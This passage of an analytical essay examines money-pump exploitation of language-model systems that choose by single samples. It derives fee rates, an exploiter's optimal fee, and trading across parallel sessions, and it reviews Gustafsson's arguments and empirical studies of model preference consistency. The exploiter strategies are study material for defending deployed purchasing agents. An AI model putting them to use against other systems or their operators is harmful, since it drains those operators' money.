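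The protection that high certainty gives in this table weakens as the number of items grows. Suppose a system ranks ten items and picks the higher-ranked of any two exactly 90% of the time. The exploiter needs ten offers on average to move it from the top item to the bottom one. It then sells the nine steps back up, which take an average of 1/0.9 offers each, or ten in total. So it collects ten fees in 20 offers, a fee rate of 1/2, which is the same rate a system would pay if it flipped a fair coin for every trade. The rate is this high because after one mistake the exploiter can charge for each of the nine steps back up.

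### Expected loss and sure loss

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) defines a set of bets as leading to a sure loss if the agent ends up with less money in every possible state of the world. It measures the size of the loss by the largest profit that an adversary could guarantee per unit staked. A money pump against an agent with fixed cyclic preferences also produces a sure loss, through trades instead of bets, because three offers are certain to cost the agent three dollars.

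No fixed number of offers guarantees a loss for the single-sample systems in these examples. The figure of 0.42 fees per offer is an expected loss. With two items and P(A over B) = 0.7, a system that starts with A refuses ten offers in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, in which case it still has A and has paid nothing.

Over many offers, though, the difference becomes small. In 1,000 offers the system pays 420 fees on average. It pays on two successive offers only if three successive samples run ABA or BAB, which has probability 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21. If the payments were independent, this probability would be 0.42² = 0.1764, so the covariance between neighbouring payments is 0.0336. Payments further apart are independent. The variance of the number of fees is therefore about 1,000 × (0.42 × 0.58 + 2 × 0.0336) ≈ 311, and the standard deviation is about 18, so the loss will almost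 always fall between $367 and $473. If the exploiter can keep making offers forever, it will collect any given sum with probability one, even though no particular offer is certain to succeed.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove a similar result for a shopper whose purchases are random. They calculate the most that an arbitrageur could extract from a record of purchases and divide it by the number of periods. With probability one, this average converges to a fixed number as the record grows. The arbitrageur needs to know only how often each price and each purchase occurs, not what the shopper will buy next. The theorem covers independent draws and also allows some dependence between periods.

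The difference still matters if the system faces only a few offers. An exploiter who can make two or three offers is sure to profit from a fixed cyclic agent but may well gain nothing from a single-sample system.

### When the fee affects the choice

So far the exploiter has charged a fee too small to matter. A real exploiter would raise the fee until the extra refusals cost more than the higher price brought in. To find that point, suppose the system adds logistic noise to the dollar value of each trade. If the offered item is worth d dollars more than the one it holds, and the fee is f, then

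P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^((f − d)/t)).

Here t is the scale of the noise in dollars. With t = $10 and no fee, the system picks A over B 70% of the time if A is worth 10 × ln(7/3) ≈ $8.47 more. Economists use the same formula for shoppers who can buy something or walk away. *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects* (Maldonado, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2020) obtains it, network effects aside, by adding a random term to the value of each product and to the value of buying nothing.

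If two items are equally good, d = 0 and the exploiter takes an average of f / (1 + e^(f/t)) dollars per offer. With t = $10, the averages are as follows.

| Fee | Chance of acceptance | Average takings per offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 47.5% | $0.48 |
| $5.00 | 37.8% | $1.89 |
| $12.78 | 21.8% | $2.78 |
| $20.00 | 11.9% | $2.38 |
| $40.00 | 1.8% | $0.72 |

With x = f/t, the takings per offer are t × x / (1 + e^x). They are largest when the derivative is zero, which gives 1 + e^x = x e^x, or x = 1 + e^(−x). The same condition appears in *Price Setting on a Network* (2019) for a single seller with no costs who faces this kind of demand. The condition's only solution is x ≈ 1.278, so the best fee is about 1.28t. Because 1 + e^x = x e^x at that fee, the takings simplify to t × e^(−x), or about 0.28t per offer. With t = $10, a thousand offers at the best fee would cost the system about $2,780,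 compared with $475 at a fee of $1.

A clear preference between the items makes the system safer against small fees, but not against an exploiter who charges different prices in each direction. Suppose A is worth $20 more than B and t is still $10. The system then picks A 88% of the time, so an exploiter charging tiny fees collects one on about 21% of offers (2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.21). But the exploiter can instead offer B plus $7.22 in cash in exchange for A. To the system this is a loss of $12.78, so it accepts 21.8% of the time. The exploiter then charges $32.78 to give A back. This is also a $12.78 loss to the system, so the acceptance rate is the same. A round trip takes about 9.18 offers and nets the exploiter $25.56, or $2.78 per offer, the same as before.

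This works for any loop and any values, provided that every pair has the same noise. Let g = f − d be the loss that the system sees in a trade. Around a closed loop the differences in value cancel, so the fees add up to the same total as the g's, and the takings per offer are

(g₁ + … + g_k) / ((1 + e^(g₁/t)) + … + (1 + e^(g_k/t))).

No term g / (1 + e^(g/t)) can exceed 0.28t, so this ratio can't either, and it equals 0.28t when every g is 1.28t. The most the system can lose per offer therefore depends only on the noise. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, the exploiter can alternate between the two items in the pair with the largest t.

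If answers are one token long and the scores for accepting and refusing differ by an amount proportional to the dollars at stake, t should rise in proportion to the sampling temperature. Halving the temperature would then halve the maximum loss per offer.

Logistic noise around fixed values, which is the Bradley–Terry model with values measured in dollars, also gives a better limit for tiny fees than any condition in the earlier table except high certainty. A trade that gains the system d dollars takes 1 + e^(−d/t) offers on average. The gains around a loop add up to zero, so the k exponential terms multiply to 1 and their average is at least 1. The loop therefore takes at least 2k offers on average, and the fee rate never exceeds 1/2, however many items there are. The system with ten items and 90% on every pair could reach 1/2 despite its high certainty, but under Bradley–Terry its top item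 would beat its bottom item far more than 90% of the time, so the exploiter would wait much longer for each mistake.

### Other assumptions that affect the loss

The loss depends heavily on whether the draws are independent. Suppose the system repeats its previous answer with probability c and otherwise draws a new one. In the two-item example, it can then pay a fee only when it draws a new answer, so the fee rate falls from 0.42 to 0.42 × (1 − c), which is 0.042 when c = 0.9. If the system always repeated its first answer, it would pay at most one fee, unless the exploiter could get a different answer by changing the wording.

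Repeated offers matter as well. Take the probabilities 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 again, and suppose the operator stops dealing with a counterparty after the first refusal. If E is the average number of fees the exploiter collects by going around the loop from A until the system refuses, then

E = 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.70 × (1 + E) = 0.909 + 0.189E,

so E = 0.909/0.811 ≈ 1.12. The expected loss is about a dollar in total, where an exploiter who could keep repeating its offers would have taken 56 cents per offer without end. A rule like this would also end dealings with honest sellers, and an exploiter might get around it by returning under another name.

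The calculations also treat an offer to swap as a choice between two items, but a system might prefer to keep what it has. If it refuses a swap with probability s before comparing the items, every acceptance probability is multiplied by 1 − s, and so is the fee rate. With s = 0.5, the system in Example 2 would pay fees at a rate of about 0.34 instead of 0.675. A preference for trading, perhaps because the prompt asks the system to find good deals, would raise the rate.

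The exploiter's knowledge is less important. With two items, the exploiter needs none, since it can always offer the item the system doesn't hold. With more items, it can estimate the probabilities from the offers the system accepts and refuses, which only takes extra time.

Finally, the system judges each offer as though no others will follow, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A single-sample system has no memory of earlier draws, but its prompt could still list the offers to come. The system might then refuse some trades because of those later offers, and the acceptance probabilities used here would no longer apply.

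### How economists measure money-pump losses

Economists usually work with records of what people bought rather than with a series of offers. Lanier and colleagues give an example with two goods. A shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are $1 and $2. Later the prices swap, and the shopper buys two units of the first good and one of the second. The shopper spends $5 each time, although the other basket would have cost $4. An arbitrageur could buy the $4 basket each time, sell the shopper the $5 basket, and make $2 overall with no goods left over.

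Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by the shopper's spending to get what they call the money pump index. For baskets x and x′ bought at prices p and p′, it is

(p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)) / (p·x + p′·x′),

which comes to 2/10, or 20%, in the example. Longer cycles have a similar formula. The index applies only when the purchases form a cycle of revealed preference, where buying one basket when another was affordable counts as preferring it.

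Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern city. They found cycles in 396 of them, but the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. These losses are hypothetical, since nobody exploited the cycles to take money from the households. The study also used shelf prices, which missed some coupon discounts, and errors of that size could explain every violation it found.

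The original estimates for the 396 households covered only cycles of two to four purchases, because the number of possible cycles grows enormously with the length of the record. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) used random sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length. His estimates for the same households closely match the original figures. Lanier and colleagues measure the total that an arbitrageur could take from the whole record, so their figure is at least as large as the profit from any one cycle.

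These measures give the money at stake in past purchases, whereas a fee rate predicts how fast a system will lose money to further offers. Random choice also affects these measures. Suppose the shopper in the example flips a coin to pick a basket, whatever the prices, and the two sets of prices are equally common. The shopper spends $4.50 on average and the arbitrageur can always buy for $4, so the long-run loss is $0.50 per period.

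Echenique and colleagues discuss a shopper who switches between two utility functions and maximises one of them on each occasion, which is close to a mixture of rankings. They show that even tiny price changes can give this shopper a positive index, and that the more the purchases under the two utility functions differ, the larger the loss. A positive index therefore doesn't show whether someone has cyclic preferences or switches between two consistent ones.

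## What the money-pump argument establishes about a random chooser

A single-sample system with transitive majorities can keep paying fees for as long as an exploiter keeps making offers. It doesn't follow that its preferences are irrational, which is what the money-pump argument concludes about an agent with cyclic preferences. That conclusion rests on four premises:

- The trades an agent accepts reveal its preferences.
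- An agent with those preferences accepts every trade in the loop.
- Paying to end up with what it already had counts against the agent's preferences.
- Someone can offer the trades.

Gustafsson states his money pumps for an agent whose preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last, so each premise needs to be re-examined when the agent's answers vary.

### Three readings of a varying answer

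Suppose a model picks A over B in 70 of 100 draws. It might have a stable preference for A and make a mistake 30% of the time. Its preference might change from one draw to the next. Or it might have no preference between A and B and pick one arbitrarily.

If the 30 draws for B are mistakes, the majority ranking is good evidence of what the model prefers. A model that always ranks A above B above C, and errs on 30%, 40% and 45% of draws for the three pairs, produces the probabilities 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. Its preferences are transitive, so it doesn't have the defect that the money-pump argument is about. It loses money because it sometimes fails to choose the option it prefers.

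This only works if the model errs less than half the time on every pair. Suppose a model prefers B to A, but in 60% of draws it picks whichever option the prompt lists first. If every prompt lists A first, the model picks A 60% of the time, and the majority choice is not the option it prefers. If half the prompts list B first, it picks B 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates models' attitudes to risk from the choices they generate, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports that being coherent about the economic content of a choice is clearly distinct from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. It leaves open whether the estimated preferences persist when a model deliberates or faces a different kind of economic choice.

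The second reading, on which the preference itself changes, fits a common account of preference. Gustafsson suggests that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y when comparing them. He likens this to a calculator, which stores no sums but has a procedure for working them out. A language model also works out each comparison from scratch, but its procedure doesn't always give the same result. If every result is a genuine preference, the model has different preferences at different times.

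The majority ranking may differ from every ranking that the model's answers come from. Suppose each answer comes from one of the rankings BACD, ACBD and ABDC, chosen with equal probability. A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats D in two. A beats C and D in all three, and B beats D in all three. The majority ranking is therefore ABCD, with no cycles or ties. No single answer comes from that ranking, although it correctly predicts what a voting system would choose.

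On this reading, each trade is an improvement according to the ranking that produced it. A person who sells a house, changes their mind and buys it back pays two sets of fees without having cyclic preferences. They may be fickle, but an argument that assumes fixed preferences can't show what is wrong with that.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no preference between the two options, either because it is indifferent or because it has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. An indifferent agent regards A and B as equally good, so any fee makes it refuse a swap. An agent with a preferential gap can't compare the two, and a small fee doesn't give it a preference. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose if one of them pays a dollar less.

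Fees can therefore help tell the readings apart. Suppose a model holds A and accepts a free swap for B half the time. With a $1 fee, an indifferent model should refuse every time, while a model with a preferential gap should still accept about half the time. A model that makes mistakes falls in between, accepting 47.5% of the time under the logistic noise used earlier with a noise scale of $10. Separating 47.5% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 1,600 draws, since 2 × √(0.25/1,600) = 0.025. A $20 fee is more informative, because the model that makes mistakes should accept only 11.9% of the time, while a model with a gap wider than $20 would still accept about half the time.

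If the model has no preference, a 70–30 split shows only how it tends to break ties, and a transitive majority ranking shows only that these tendencies form a consistent order. The majority ranking therefore establishes transitive preferences only if the variation is error and the errors are in the minority for every pair. Even then, the model is worse off when it acts on an error.

### Seeing the offers coming

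The agent in the standard money pump judges each trade in isolation. One reply is that an agent who knew about the whole series would refuse to take part, and Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard version. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, holds A, and knows that it will get three offers: C for A, then B for C, then A for B with a fee. It can see that if it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third and end up with A minus the fee, which it likes less than C. So it trades A for C and stops there, without paying to get A back.

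Philosophers have designed money pumps that still work against such an agent. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) describes one by Wlodek Rabinowicz in which the exploiter makes exactly three offers but repeats any that the agent refuses. Refusing the first offer then no longer guarantees that the agent keeps what it has, and reasoning back from the last offer leads the agent to accept all three. Dougherty objects that this reasoning relies on predictions about situations the agent could reach only by choosing irrationally. After one irrational choice, the agent might reasonably stop trusting itself to choose well.

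Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for a small fee, with no further offers. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept C at the end because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would take B when offered, because it prefers B to C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. It prefers A minus the fee, so it pays to keep A, which it already had.

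Foresight helps a random chooser much more than it helps a cyclic agent. Take the two-item system with P(A over B) = 0.7, and suppose it knows that it will get 1,000 offers to swap the item it holds for the other one, at a dollar per swap. Its last draw picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 whatever it holds at that point, so earlier trades don't change its chances of ending up with either item. If it cares only about the final item, it should refuse the first 999 offers. Starting from A, it then pays $0.30 on average, compared with about $420 if it judges each offer separately.

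This assumes that the system works out the right answer each time, although its reasoning is also a random sample. If it mistakenly accepts 1% of the early offers, it pays about $10. It also needs to know how many offers are coming. A purchasing system that receives one message at a time usually doesn't know this, and its prompt may not mention earlier or later offers.

Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because being exploited by someone who knows more needn't be a sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz likewise describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. An exploiter that has recorded thousands of a system's answers, and trades with a fresh session that has seen none of them, doesn't meet this condition. The session still pays the fees, but paying them isn't evidence of irrational preferences.

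The Upfront Money Pump can also work against a system with transitive preferences if the system makes errors when it chooses. Suppose the system ranks A above B above C, but chooses A over B with probability 0.70, B over C with probability 0.60, and A over C with probability 0.55. It starts with A. An exploiter offers to trade it B for A and, if it refuses, C for A, with no fee for either trade. The system keeps A with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. If A is worth at least $10 more to it than either alternative, it loses at least 0.615 × $10 = $6.15 on average. If it could make one reliable decision beforehand, it would be better off paying the exploiter any amount less than $6.15 not to make the offers.

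Gustafsson considers the objection that such a payment is sensible if the agent can't make its future self turn down the later trades. He replies that he is criticizing the agent's preferences, because their cyclic structure prevents it from securing A for free. This reply doesn't apply to a random chooser with a stable, transitive ranking. Such a chooser would refuse both trades if it followed its ranking, and the payment is worthwhile only because its draws are unreliable.

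### Sticking to a plan

An agent can also resist a money pump through resolute choice, which means deciding at the start to refuse every trade and then keeping to that decision. Gustafsson counts six versions of this response in the literature and rejects them all as answers to the argument. In one version, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. He considers it irrational to choose against a preference that already takes into account everything the agent cares about. In another, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants the trades. This protects its money, but Gustafsson counts it as a success for the money-pump argument because it suggests that something was wrong with the original preferences.

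These objections don't apply to a system whose departures from its ranking are errors. If it prefers A to B and plans to keep A, following the plan overrules only mistaken draws, never its preference. The objections are stronger if each draw expresses a real preference, because the system must then override a draw that favours B to follow a plan it chose on a different draw.

The dispute is harder to settle for agents with preferential gaps. An agent that holds A and can't compare it with B may swap A for B. If it also can't compare B with A minus a dollar, it may then swap B for A minus a dollar. It has paid a dollar to get back what it had, although neither choice went against its preferences. The agent can avoid this by following a rule that it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers,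 the rule never requires it to act against a preference.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. By the time the agent chooses between B and A minus a dollar, it can no longer have A for free, and he regards the missed chance as a sunk cost that shouldn't affect the choice. He recommends instead that the agent refuse the first swap, because it might lead to a loss and can't lead to anything better. He then constructs a longer series of offers in which this caution leads the agent to pay at the outset. The disagreement is about whether past options may affect what it is rational to do now. An operator who only wants to avoid needless fees can adopt the rule without settling that question, since following the rule doesn't sacrifice anything the system cares about.

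Gustafsson also points out that the two-step version is a poor way to exploit an agent. The agent isn't required to accept the second trade, so the exploiter may end up having only swapped B for A. Random draws and repeated offers largely remove this risk. A system that accepts each trade half the time accepts both on the first attempt only a quarter of the time, but an exploiter who can keep repeating the second offer has to make it only twice on average.

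A plan or a rule of this kind refers to earlier choices, and a single-sample system has no record of them. It can't use either unless the software around the model stores that record.

### Whether the loss counts against the preferences

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) identifies a pattern in many arguments about rationality. The arguments show that certain attitudes lead to choices with some undesirable feature, and conclude that the attitudes are irrational. Gustafsson supports this inference with two principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent to choose irrationally in even one possible situation. How unlikely the situation is doesn't matter, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

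Following a transitive ranking never forces an agent to pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. A system that acts on a single sample pays for such trades only because it departs from its majority ranking. The money-pump argument therefore gives no reason to call the ranking irrational, but the fees do count against acting on one sample, and having a transitive ranking doesn't protect the system from them.

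How serious this fault is depends on how often the draws depart from the ranking. At any temperature above zero, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, as some does, there is always some chance of the minority answer, so no sampled system is completely safe from an exploiter with unlimited offers. With P(A over B) = 0.999, though, the exploiter collects only about one fee per 500 offers. The size of the loss is a more useful test of irrationality than whether a system can be exploited in principle, because every sampled system, including this one, would be irrational by the latter test.

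A temperature of zero removes this problem for one-token answers. If the most likely answers form a ranking, and the wording stays the same, the system follows that ranking exactly. But the way a language model works doesn't guarantee that the answers form a ranking, because "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" are different prompts, and the model computes separate probabilities for each. Training may make the answers consistent, but the procedure for choosing tokens does not.

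A stronger claim about exploitation is common in writing on AI safety, but the theorems usually cited as proof don't establish it. The claim is that sufficiently capable systems will come to have coherent preferences, because systems without them would lose things they value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's choices can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, which include transitivity and completeness (having no preferential gaps). Exploitation and loss don't appear in that theorem or in Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

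One reply is that some theorems do connect coherence with loss. Andrews uses a result by Bruno de Finetti about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are certain to lose the agent money. An agent that bets at its stated probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if those probabilities are consistent with a single probability distribution. But this theorem doesn't restrict what the agent prefers. Gustafsson's arguments are about preferences, but they depend on premises that one can reasonably doubt, such as his view of sunk costs. He also concludes that rational agents have coherent preferences, not that capable AI systems will.

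Another reply is that decision theory is about what agents do, so a system that keeps paying fees has a problem whatever its internal states. This seems right for a purchasing system, which would pay the same fees whether its choices varied because of errors, changing preferences or arbitrary picks. But the reply doesn't support the claim about theorems, because a system can avoid the losses by following a rule about past options or by never meeting an exploiter, and neither gives it complete and transitive preferences.

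### What an exploiter needs

Gustafsson's argument requires only that a money pump be possible, but an operator also needs to know how likely one is. An exploiter must be able to do at least three things.

The exploiter needs repeated access to the system. If P(A over B) = 0.99, it has to make about 100 offers on average before the system gives up A for B. At one offer a month, that would take more than eight years. The trades must also be reversible, so the system can return to what it held before. A company can switch between two cloud providers many times, but it can't trade back fuel it has burned. Finally, the exploiter must be able to charge a fee and keep it. If a swap costs the exploiter $3 in paperwork and the system will pay only $1, the exploiter loses money.

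An exploiter can get repeat access without returning to the same session if an operator runs many copies of a model at once. It can trade with some copies in one direction and with others in the opposite direction. Suppose a company runs 200 sessions, of which 100 hold A and 100 hold B, with P(A over B) = 0.7 in each. An exploiter offers each session one swap for the other item, for a $1 fee. On average, 30 of the sessions with A accept B, and 70 of the sessions with B accept A, so the company pays $100. It now has 140 A's and 60 B's, a net gain of 40 A's that needed only 40 swaps, or $40. The other $60 paid for 30 swaps in each direction, which cancelled out.

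No session in this example traded more than once, and none returned to what it started with. So whether an agent was money-pumped depends on whether we count each conversation or the whole model as the agent. Andrews suggests giving a model one role per batch of test questions and checking consistency within that role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The company's sessions all have the same role, and one account pays for all of them, so it makes sense to count them together. Their majority preference for A over B is consistent, but it did not prevent the $60 loss.

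Dougherty's own money pump has a similar structure. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. Mr Whippee offers her strawberry in exchange for her vanilla and a fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each swap improves her collection by her own preferences, whatever she decides about the other two. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each but less money. The argument assumes that her decisions don't influence one another. If refusing the first swap would cause her to refuse the rest, she might do better to refuse it. Sessions without shared memory meet this assumption almost perfectly, because no session has access to another's decisions.

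The exploiter doesn't have to intend any harm. Dougherty imagines Mr Whippee as a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they like and asks only for a token payment. Lanier and colleagues make the related point that shoppers' vulnerability to a money pump also indicates that they are buying inefficiently. A system can even run up these costs without any exploiter. Suppose it chooses between two suppliers each month by drawing one answer, with P(A over B) = 0.7, and every change of supplier costs $50 in paperwork. On average, it changes supplier in 42% of months, or about five times a year, at a yearly cost of about $252. For many deployed systems, such switching costs are probably a more common problem than a deliberate money pump.

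### Measured exploitation

Andrews describes *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), in which Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper find that language models' inconsistent probabilities and intransitive preference orderings are directly exploitable. They build Dutch books from the probabilities and money pumps from the orderings, and propose to repair the inconsistencies by post-processing the models' outputs. Their money pumps exploit orderings that are already intransitive, so they don't test whether a transitive majority ranking protects a system that acts on single draws.

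Andrews and Sarkar (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, though of probabilities rather than preferences. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked about 14 overlapping events. They put each question in a separate session to imitate users who ask related questions without shared context. They then applied Andrews's measure of sure loss, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

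In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last figure should be the sum of the other two, 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range for (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the combined range for 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 0.011 for every unit staked.

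For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.002067 per unit staked, or about 21 cents on every $100. This was the lowest figure of the 15 models. The highest was 0.1994, or about $20 on every $100, for Mistral Small 3.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 1% of the stake for 6 of the 100 combinations and below 0.1% for 52. Nobody could collect this money, because the models weren't offering to bet. Andrews and Sarkar use the profits to measure inconsistency.

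Random sampling wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of the questions, and averaging the answers before calculating the profit reduced the profit only modestly. Unlike in the single-sample examples, where single answers vary but the majority answers are consistent, the model's answers here hardly vary between samples but are inconsistent across questions, so taking more samples wouldn't help much. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt often increased it. Andrews and Sarkar found significant increases when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%, and one of the largest when the person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

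The size of a guaranteed profit means little without a limit on the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books by checking whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, whether a broader event gets at least as much probability as a narrower one, and whether probabilities add up exactly as they should. It treats this as a yes-or-no test, because a bettor who finds any guaranteed profit can multiply it by raising every stake. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by fixing the total stake in their calculation. An exploiter who charges fees can't raise them as freely, since a system will usually refuse more often as the fee rises.

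*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes Andrews and Sarkar's work as measurement only. It proposes using Dutch books in training too, by having traders of limited ability look for profitable bets against the model. This would address inconsistent probabilities, but a model with consistent probabilities could still choose differently from one sample to the next.

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures a model's choice probabilities, confirms that its majority preferences are transitive, and then charges it fees around a loop while it acts on single samples. Song and colleagues tested transitivity but didn't offer the models any trades, so rates such as 0.42 and 0.56 fees per offer are still predictions. The experiment would be fairly simple. A program could offer swaps to fresh sessions, record which ones they accept, and compare the fees collected per offer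 with the rate predicted from the choice probabilities. If the two differed, either the fee probably changed the model's choices or the model treated an offer to swap differently from a plain choice between two options.

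## What repeated sampling of language models shows

Fee rates depend on choice probabilities, which several research groups have estimated for real models by asking the same question many times. Most of these groups mainly wanted to know whether a model's answers follow a ranking, but their data also contain some evidence about how often a single answer departs from that ranking.

### Pooled answers and fitted rankings

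Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of large models come close to a consistent ranking. The researchers asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions of events such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, ran it ten more times with the options swapped, and combined the 20 answers to estimate the preference for each pair.

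There are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, which an algorithm chose as the most informative. To these answers they fitted a Thurstonian model. It gives each event X a score that varies from draw to draw, following a normal distribution with mean μ(X) and variance σ²(X). The choice probabilities are then

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y))),

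where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This probability exceeds one half exactly when μ(X) is larger than μ(Y), so the fitted majorities always follow the order of the means. Because the fit can't produce a cycle, the evidence for consistency is how well it predicts the model's choices on other pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that its accuracy rises steadily with the scale of the model. They also looked for cycles directly in random sets of three events. The probability of a cycle fell sharply with scale, to below 1% for the largest models.

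This is good evidence that large models' pooled answers roughly follow a ranking, but it shows much less about single answers. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the answers for each pair to one winner before calculating accuracy, so with enough answers per pair, a model that picks the higher-ranked event 51% of the time would score as well as one that picks it 99% of the time. If an exploiter traded back and forth between two items, the first model would pay a fee on about 50% of offers (2 × 0.51 × 0.49) and the second on about 2% (2 × 0.99 × 0.01).

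The low cycle rate also doesn't show that single answers are consistent. If it counts cycles among majorities, it puts no limit on how much single answers vary. Even if it counts cycles among single draws, many pairs could still be coin flips. Suppose a model sorts the 500 events into five tiers of 100. It always picks the event in the higher tier, and flips a coin when both are in the same tier. A random pair is then a coin flip with probability 99/499, or about 20%. Single answers can form a cycle only if all three events are in the same tier, which has probability 99/499 × 98/498 ≈ 3.9%, and then only a quarter of the time. The cycle rate is therefore just under 1%, even though about one pair in five is a coin flip. An exploiter can choose which pairs to offer, so it can offer only pairs from the same tier and collect a fee on about half its offers.

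When results from the two listing orders are pooled, a probability of 0.5 can mean that a model is equally likely to pick either option in each order, or that it picks the same letter every time. When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two events, it often picks the one labelled A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favours B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. If a system always picks the option listed first, an exploiter who lists the offered item first collects a fee on every offer, while one who lists it second collects nothing. An exploiter facing a system that picks at random would collect a fee on about half the offers in either order.

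An operator can also learn little about the effect of temperature from the fitted means. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, as one would expect if temperature changes the size of a majority but not its direction. The ranking can therefore look the same at two settings even if single answers vary much more at one of them.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the ranking with free-form answers by asking open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum to save from a fire, and checking whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. Many of their answers still differed from the top-ranked option, although some of these mismatches may come from the different kind of question or the larger number of options.

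*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which evaluates language models on four axioms of expected-utility theory, defines transitivity for a fixed relation, in which a model either weakly prefers one gamble to another or doesn't. To apply this definition to a model whose answers vary, an experimenter must first reduce the answers for each pair to a single preference, which doesn't show how close the split was.

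*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. It fits a separate ranking for each model in each of four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the 28 rankings predict 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and the least accurate predicts 88.9%. The models also passed the paper's transitivity checks.

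If those left-out choices are majorities, these figures don't limit how much single answers can vary. If they are single draws, then on average a draw agrees with the majority at least 94.4% of the time. The average fee rate for trading between two items would then be at most 2 × 0.944 × 0.056 ≈ 0.11, because variation in p across pairs can only lower the average of 2p(1 − p) for a given average p. An exploiter could still look for the pairs on which the model's answers vary most.

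### Sixty thousand choices between gambles

Song and colleagues tested the transitivity conditions directly, without fitting a score to each option. They used three sets of five gambles based on Tversky's experiments and two sets from a 2014 study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. Each set gives 20 questions, one for each pair in each order. They wrote every question in six formats, with the odds as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". Ten Llama models answered each version under ten seeds, giving 60,000 choices in total.

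Half of the models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The rest were chat or instruct versions, trained further to follow a user's requests. Some base models rambled when left to write freely. One chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither. Song and colleagues therefore restricted every answer to a single token. They pooled the answers from the two listing orders, which gave 20 answers for each pair of gambles in each format.

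Song and colleagues measured the evidence for each condition with a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the observed answers if the condition holds, divided by their probability if the choice probabilities are unrestricted. They treated a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the condition and a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it. They tested each condition 300 times, once for each combination of ten models, five sets and six formats. Only one test gave substantial evidence against transitive majorities, and ten gave substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings.

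All 11 violations came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct, including the only violation of transitive majorities. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs. Song and colleagues suspect that the additional training these models received contributed, but their experiment can't establish the cause.

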